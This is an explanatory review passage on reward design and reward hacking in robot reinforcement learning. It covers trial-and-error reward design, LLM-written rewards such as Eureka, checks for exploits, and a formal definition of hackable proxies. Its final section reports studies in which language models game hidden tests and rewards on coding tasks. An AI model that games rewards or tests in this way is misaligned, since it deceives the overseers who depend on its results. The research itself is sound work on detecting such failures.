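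Some overlap between stages can still help. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) gives robots rewards from later stages during earlier ones, and reports that they learn to move towards the target while lifting.

Foong and colleagues tested a reward that switched from grasping to the second task at a fixed time, whether or not the hand had grasped the block. Policies trained with this reward succeeded 32 per cent of the time when the second task was pushing an object, 10 per cent when it was pressing a button, and never on the other three tasks. They often pursued the second task without learning a stable grasp. The full method succeeded 62 to 79 per cent of the time, but it also trained separate policies for the two parts and chose among several grasps, so the timing of the switch accounts for only some of the difference.

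## How faulty reward terms are found and revised

Designers often discover a faulty gate, cap or penalty only after training a policy with it. The usual cycle is to write a reward, train a policy, watch a video of the result, and add or change a term to stop whatever went wrong. The revised reward can create a new problem. In Irpan's story, designers added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the hand picked it up and threw it. Designers can also revise the reward when the fault is elsewhere. In Frizza's log, the fault was in the simulated scene, and none of the changes to the reward was necessary.

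### An experiment with 30 reward designers

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. In a separate experiment, 30 people with experience or advanced training in the field, 17 of them PhD students, had an hour to design a reward for a simple simulated task.

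In the task, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants chose these numbers, the learning algorithm and its settings.

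A reward of 1 for each step without hunger, and 0 otherwise, expresses the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97 per cent of participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well at the task as the best policy under the exact reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the submitted rewards passed this test, but only 47 per cent passed when they were in opposite corners.

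One participant's reward was 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking at the water, which earns 0.3 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Even if the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, it earns 2.7 on the way, about 10 while eating, and −9 on the thirsty walk back. That is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, less than half of what it earns by staying at the water. A gripper may likewise hover beside a cube because hovering earns more reward than finishing the task.

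Most participants (83 per cent) chose the reward values by judging how good each situation was in itself. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time, and Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards.

The experiment also found that participants had overfitted, tuning a reward to one algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 (68 per cent) had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. A separate test ranked 5,196 rewards by how well the agent learned the task, once with a discount of 1 per cent a step and once with 20 per cent. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A poor result after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward itself is wrong.

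The exact error rates may not apply to robotics, where rewards have more terms and designers have more than an hour. But choosing four numbers for a grid should be easier than designing a robot's reward.

### Language models take over the cycle

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the cycle with GPT-4, a language model that can write code. Their system works as follows.

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward.
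2. It writes 16 candidate rewards as code that reports the value of each term separately.
3. The system trains a policy on each candidate and scores it with the benchmark's own measure of the task, such as the success rate.
4. The system keeps the reward whose policy scored highest and summarises how each of its terms changed during training.
5. GPT-4 uses the summary to write 16 revised rewards, for example by changing weights or adding terms, and the cycle repeats.

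The researchers ran five searches of five rounds each per task, training 400 policies. In 2023, Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards did as well as or better than those written by human experts on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. The claim that Eureka beat the experts on 83 per cent of tasks therefore seems to include ties. Removing the statistics for each reward term lowered the average score by 28.6 per cent on the nine tasks where they tested this.

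Many variants have followed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) reimplements 14 methods and compares six of them on 21 simulated tasks, with the newer Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards instead of a single winner, did best on three of the four benchmarks, but most differences between methods were small. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model.

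### What selects the winning reward

In Eureka, GPT-4 writes the rewards, and the search selects among them by how well the resulting policies score on the benchmark. If throwing the object counts as success, then regardless of who wrote the rewards, the search can select one that teaches throwing.

The October study's score for Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks, counts an episode as successful if it meets the success condition for at least one step. Consider a hypothetical lifting task with this rule, where the object must be within 5 cm of a point 20 cm above the table. An object thrown straight up at 2 m/s would stay in that range for 0.21 seconds, or about four steps at 20 steps a second. If one candidate reward produced successful throws in 95 per cent of episodes and another produced proper lifts in 90 per cent, the search would keep the one that produced throws.

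In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of standing behind a package and pushing it to a goal while staying in contact with it. When trained with a reward from Eureka, the humanoid threw the package to the goal instead.

The RDA system selects rewards by checking how the trained policies behave. GPT-5, a model that can interpret images, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several rewards. After a policy has been trained with each reward, GPT-5 examines frames from the policy's attempts, scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the code.

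Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, with three training runs each. They measured success with the benchmark's own test. To measure alignment, they used another model, GPT-4.1, to rate how well the behaviour in a video followed the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Alignment, tabletop | Success, tabletop | Alignment, humanoid | Success, humanoid |
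|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | slightly above 42% |
| Written by people, with shaping | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |

On the humanoid tasks, the success rate alone would have favoured Eureka slightly, although its policies followed the instructions much less closely.

In the package task, RDA's early policy also reached the goal the wrong way, by leaning its torso against the package. GPT-5 detected the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the lower of the two hands' contact readings. With this contact gate, pushing with one hand or throwing earns nothing for forward movement. Alignment rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the following rounds, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. However, RDA also has GPT-5 include a large one-time reward for success, which a throw may still earn unless that reward also requires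 contact.

The alignment results favour RDA partly because a vision-language model both selects its rewards and rates the finished policies. The model that selects the rewards is also given the value of each reward term and has to cite those values as evidence, so a faulty term could make the behaviour it encourages look more successful.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that two of its researchers rated 257 video clips to check whether high scores meant good behaviour. They judged whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so in the way they expected. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's target reward. The raters found all nine unnatural, and some of the robots flailed wildly.

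The benchmark's own reward was at least partly at fault. The researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward. In another task, where a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch, one policy that scored well on the benchmark's reward pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, about the weight of 300 kg.

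A visual judge would not reliably catch such failures, because force and speed are hard to see. For the policies with the highest benchmark scores, ratings by Claude Opus 5 differed from those scores by about 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while human ratings differed by about 0.23.

The study also introduced two search methods that differ only in how they rank candidates. ERA-S uses the benchmark's reward or success test, and ERA-U uses a visual judge. They came first and second by benchmark score, but neither consistently produced both success and natural movement on the humanoid and patient-care tasks. Only two people rated the clips, and both had worked on the study, but identifying failures as obvious as hopping backwards does not require a large panel.

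### Ranking sample trajectories before training

Designers can catch some exploits before training. They write out a few sample trajectories, meaning complete records of what the robot and object do in an episode, and compute the return of each. If a bad trajectory earns more than a good one, the reward is wrong.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person states which trajectory in each pair is better, and the program checks whether the reward agrees:

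coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The test is easy to apply to the earlier lifting example, in which the robot should hold an object 0.2 m above the table for 5 seconds. The four sample trajectories are:

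- **Idle:** the arm stays away from the object.
- **Hover:** the open hand stays beside the object on the table.
- **Throw:** the hand throws the object straight up at 6 m/s, and it lands back beside the hand.
- **Lift:** the hand grips the object and holds it at 0.2 m.

Lifting should receive the highest reward, and hovering should receive more than throwing or idling. The designer can leave throwing and idling unranked, which leaves five pairs to check. The table compares three rewards. The last one rewards height, up to a cap, only while the hand grips the object, and adds 0.1 per second while the hand is next to it.

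| Reward | Idle | Hover | Throw | Lift | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, no cap | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Height, capped at 0.2 m | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Capped height while gripped, plus nearness | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.50 | 1 |

With the plain height reward, the throw earns more than the lift, so the designer knows about the exploit before training starts. With the cap, the lift earns the most, but throwing still earns more than hovering. A policy that has not yet learned to grip could therefore learn to knock the object upwards. The third reward puts all five pairs in the right order.

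A coefficient of 1 applies only to the trajectories tested. The designer would not learn from it that a policy could pin the object against a wall unless the test included that case. A coefficient of 1 also does not rule out a local optimum such as hovering. As in any comparison of returns, the designer has to use the actual time limit, discount and rule for ending an episode.

A useful test of a reward needs failures that look partly successful, like the wrong-drawer attempts used to check visual reward models. During development of ERA-U, the researchers checked whether each candidate reward scored a scripted expert higher than a policy that moved at random. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates. The language model may have written only rewards that met this low standard, but the plain height reward would pass too, because a random policy rarely lifts anything.

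Some evidence suggests that the coefficient helps people write better rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone saw 15 pairs of clips with an expert's preferences, and the return of each clip under their current weights. Six people also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on their final rewards touched down on the landing pad 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for policies trained on the other five people's rewards. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few participants. The task was still laborious, as people who saw the coefficient made an average of 44 adjustments and the others made 50.

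### Checks during and after training

Other checks cover faults that sample trajectories miss.

| Check | Fault it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rank sample trajectories before training | A known exploit that earns more than the task | Exploits nobody thought of, and local optima |
| Log each reward term separately | A term that dominates the others, pays too early or never pays | Bad behaviour that earns every term |
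| Measure success in a way that training did not use | A loose success test | Anything the new measure also ignores |
| Watch several separately trained policies | Strange behaviour that no measure covers | Rare failures, and things the camera cannot show |

Logging each reward term separately can distinguish failures that have the same total reward. A hovering arm earns nearly all of the nearness reward and nothing for lifting. When the arm throws the object, the height reward jumps while the nearness reward falls. Such a log also pointed to the low lifting threshold in Isaac Lab's example. Averages over an episode can hide these patterns, so the designer also needs the values at each step.

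The separate success measure should test what the reward leaves out. If the robot earns a bonus for lifting the object above a certain height, the designer could check whether the hand still holds it during the last second. A measure is no longer independent once the search uses it to choose rewards. Eureka's reported results have this limitation because the same task score selected the rewards and measured the final policies. For a humanoid running task, that score was forward speed. When a person instead described what looked wrong and GPT-4 revised the reward, the humanoid ran more slowly, at 5.58 instead of 7.53 on the benchmark's speed measure, but 15 of 20 people who compared videos preferred the slower run.

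Designers should watch policies from several training runs because the same reward can lead to different behaviours. If one run in five produces a policy that throws the object, a designer who checks one run has a 20 per cent chance of seeing it. Checking three runs raises the chance to 49 per cent, and checking ten to 89 per cent.

The videos also have to show the part of the scene that matters. In the October study, the visual judge scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers found the problem only when people inspected the clips, and they then rendered the clips again from a better angle.

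## When an unplanned solution counts as gaming

Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways to judge whether a policy's unexpected behaviour is a fault. Researchers testing a learning algorithm want to know how well it pursues whatever objective they give it, so they see a loophole it finds as a sign that the algorithm works. Someone who wants bricks stacked would call the same behaviour a failure, because a flipped brick is not a stacked one.

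Their essay contrasts the flipped brick with Move 37, a pivotal move that surprised experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The rules of Go define winning completely, so a win counts however strange the moves, but few robot tasks have such complete rules. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. In practice, a designer can ask which requirements the reward omits and whether the behaviour violates them.

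### Pushing a can instead of grasping it

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, trained a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. For each simulated task discussed here, they trained it first on 1,000 demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. One task was to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed the robot grasping the can, carrying it and putting it down, but after reinforcement learning the model pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push when the task was to place one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut".

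The reward was 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failure, so a successful push received the same reward as a successful grasp. Li and colleagues describe pushing as more efficient, but the reward did not measure efficiency. *PolicyTrim* (2026) points out that a reward for success alone does not distinguish a short solution from a long one.

Pushing probably became more common because it succeeded more often. The training algorithm compares eight attempts at a time and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the robot grasps in four attempts and succeeds once, then pushes in four and succeeds three times. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success scores +1 and each failure −1. The grasps' scores add up to −2 and the pushes' scores to +2, so the algorithm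 makes pushing more likely.

Li and colleagues also made it easier for the model to depart from the demonstrations. They made its actions more random during practice and left out the KL penalty, which would have kept it close to its starting behaviour.

Success on the can task rose from 28.1 to 61.2 per cent. An earlier, longer version of the paper, *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), also reports a rise from 28.7 to 37.5 per cent for placing an object to the right of another. These figures count pushes and grasps together, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from pushing. The pushcut examples come from simulation, and the tests on real arms used other tasks.

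If the designer only wants the can beside the pot, pushing is a legitimate solution. It would be a fault if the can had to stay upright and the robot knocked it over. A slow push tips a can when the finger touches it higher than

height = width / (2 × friction coefficient)

For a can 6.6 cm wide and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the limit is 6.6 cm, just over halfway up a 12 cm drink can. An open can might also spill without falling over. A success test that checked only the can's position would miss both problems.

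### Punching a box over a wall

*Creativity in Robot Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vargas, Bhoite and Barati Farimani, 2019) presents an unplanned strategy as an achievement. It defines creativity as the ability to find new ways around obstacles to a goal without help. A simulated arm had to move a box to a target on the same table, past either a 3 cm wall or a shallow ditch. In two of the three experiments, the target was always out of the arm's reach.

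The researchers expected the arm to throw the box. The arm first learned to punch the box against the table, which compressed the flexible material so that the box sprang over the obstacle. With more training, the arm also learned to grab and throw the box, which often earned more reward.

Vargas and colleagues find it intriguing that the arm used the box's elasticity, which was not included in its observations. But a policy can learn from the result of a punch without measuring elasticity, as long as punching leads to higher returns.

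The arm lost 1 point for every step before the box reached the target, up to 60 points per episode. Vargas and colleagues chose this simple reward to avoid steering the arm towards their own solution. The punch was a success for that purpose, but it would be a failure for a designer with a fragile box. The reward would also penalise careful handling, because it takes more steps.

It is also unclear whether the trick would work on a real table. To travel 25 cm through the air, a box launched at 45 degrees needs a speed of about 1.6 m/s, which it would reach by falling 12.5 cm. A rubber block pressed by the gripper might spring back that fast, but a wooden one would not. Vargas and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the simulation limits their study. If the simulated box is springier than the real one, the policy has exploited an error in the simulator.

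### When holding on is the failure

Throwing can be exactly what the designer wants, as it was for the Scoop-and-Toss robot. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Handover*, trained one robot hand to throw an object and another to catch it. At each step, the reward was

reward = exp(−20 × *d*) + *v* − 0.003 × *τ*²

where *d* is the distance from the object to its target and *v* is the object's speed towards the catcher, limited to between −0.1 and 0.1. The last term penalises *τ*, the size of the joint torques.

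When Huang and colleagues left out the speed term, the robot often kept hold of the object. The formula suggests that holding on is a local optimum. If *d* is in metres, the distance term is 0.14 at 10 cm from the target but only 0.00005 at 50 cm, so a weak throw that lands well short earns almost nothing and still incurs a torque penalty. An accurate throw would earn far more. Without the distance term, the robot threw the object hard but inaccurately.

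Even the full reward left out some requirements, such as repeatability, which matters because a catcher does better when throws land in the same place. Huang and colleagues measured this separately, with ten real throws from each starting grip. The landing points had standard deviations of 2.4 and 4.3 cm in the two directions across the table when the object began in a firm grip, and 5.1 and 8.7 cm when it began on an open hand.

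Another unstated requirement was that the skill should work on new objects. Policies trained without a rod often threw with only a few fingers. On familiar objects, they succeeded almost as often as policies trained with a rod (94 per cent of attempts compared with 95), but on new objects they succeeded less often (26 per cent compared with 37). The designers fixed this by adding the rod to training, without changing the reward.

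Huang and colleagues describe throwing as safer than a direct handover because the two robots cannot collide. This reasoning would not apply to a person standing nearby. In tests with sandbags on the real robots, the catcher succeeded in only 33 to 60 per cent of attempts, depending on the object's shape.

The table gives a judgement of each case.

| Behaviour | What the reward left unstated | Is it gaming? |
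|---|---|---|
| Pushing the can | Possibly nothing, or that the can should stay upright | Not if only the position matters |
| Punching the box | Gentleness, and physics that match a real box | Yes, if the box must survive or the method must work on a real robot |
| Throwing to the catcher | Repeatability, new objects, safety near people | No, because throwing is the task |
| Keeping hold of the object | Nothing that explains the failure | No, it is a local optimum |

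### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the problem by comparing two rewards. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy is the reward used in training. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) > J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) and J<sub>true</sub>(π′) < J<sub>true</sub>(π)

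J is a policy's average return. Changing from π to π′ therefore raises the proxy return but lowers the true one.

In the lifting example, suppose the true reward is 1 point for every second the hand holds the object up, minus 1 point if the object falls. One proxy adds up the object's height over time, and the other adds it up only while the hand holds the object. The object leaves the hand at 6 m/s in the throw, and the table leaves out the tiny reward earned before release.

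| Policy | True return | Height | Height while held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Throw | −1 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Hold for 5 seconds | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Switching from holding to throwing raises the plain height return by 0.50 and lowers the true return by 6, so plain height is hackable. With the contact gate, no switch among these three policies raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. Idling and throwing tie, which the definition allows.

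The gate no longer passes if policies can behave randomly. A policy that holds the object in 10 per cent of episodes and throws it in the rest has an average gated return of 0.10, but its true return is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4. Switching to this policy from idling, which scores 0 on both, therefore raises the gated return and lowers the true one. The same is true of any mixture that holds the object in some episodes but fewer than one in six.

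Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the comparison includes all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only in two trivial cases. Either it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Limiting the comparison to policies with close to the best proxy return does not remove the problem. However, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies that do not all behave alike.

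They acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict", because one conflicting pair makes a proxy hackable even if training would never reach it. They suggest ignoring pairs whose true returns differ by less than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 point, the gated reward passes for every mixture of the three policies, while plain height still fails because throwing instead of holding loses 6 points of true return. They stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked.

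The definition does not determine whether pushcut is gaming, because it takes the true reward as given. If the designer cares only about the can's final position, a successful push and a successful grasp score the same under both rewards. If the true reward also penalises spills, the same push may count as hacking.

### Do stronger learners game more?

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied how faulty rewards affect learners of different capability, using the video game Riverraid and simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose treatment. The experiments varied the size of the neural network, the precision of its actions, the accuracy of its observations and the length of training. By Skalse and colleagues' count, optimising the proxy reward led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings.

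Some of the changes were sudden. In one traffic task, the proxy was the vehicles' average speed, but the true aim was a short average commute. Smaller networks let self-driving cars merge onto a main road, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Larger networks stopped the self-driving cars from merging. Average speed rose because the many cars on the main road no longer slowed down, but the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

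More capable learners sometimes did better on the true reward. In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and improved on both measures, although some policies exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start. Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking even when the proxy and true rewards had a clear positive correlation.

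A lifting reward could produce a similar jump. With the plain height reward, a single throw gets more reward than the 5-second hold once the arm can throw faster than about 5.2 m/s. If those are the only two options, a small increase in the arm's speed limit past that point switches the policy with the highest reward from holding to throwing, and the true return drops from 5 to −1.

More recent studies test language models, mostly on programming tasks, with mixed results. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how well programs do on visible and hidden tests. The gap is smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest have one. In *EvilGenie* (2025), more capable Anthropic reasoning models hack rewards less often, but reward hacking shows no significant trend over time across all the models tested.

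Other results show the opposite or no improvement. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that hacking on its coding tasks appeared only above a certain model size. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that increasing model size to 14 billion parameters does not eliminate hacking in simple grid worlds that models navigate through text.

Training may affect exploit rates more than model size does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version given additional reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, reports that the exploit rate was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, but warns against inferring a general effect of scale from differences between models.

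These results may not carry over to robots. *SpecBench* attributes the smaller gaps partly to stronger models being better at working out the intent behind a specification. A robot policy that receives only joint angles, object positions and a reward has no written specification to interpret, so greater capability can help it find higher rewards but not understand what the designer meant. A vision-language-action model does receive an instruction, but reinforcement learning still reinforces whatever behaviour passes the success test.

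Exploits have been documented in manipulation, but apparently no published test has examined whether they become more common as learners become more capable. The drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues showed that training favours outcomes that score above average, including wrong ones, but did not compare weaker and stronger learners. Li and colleagues varied the model's initial skill. On the can task, models that had seen no demonstrations never succeeded, even after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of models that had seen 100 demonstrations from 9.4 to 51.6 per cent, compared with the 61.2 per cent reached with 1,000. But these success rates do not measure how often each model pushed.

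A direct test could use a lifting reward with a known loophole, such as no cap on height. Researchers would vary the network size, training time and arm speed separately, and record both the reward and whether the object was still in the hand at the end.
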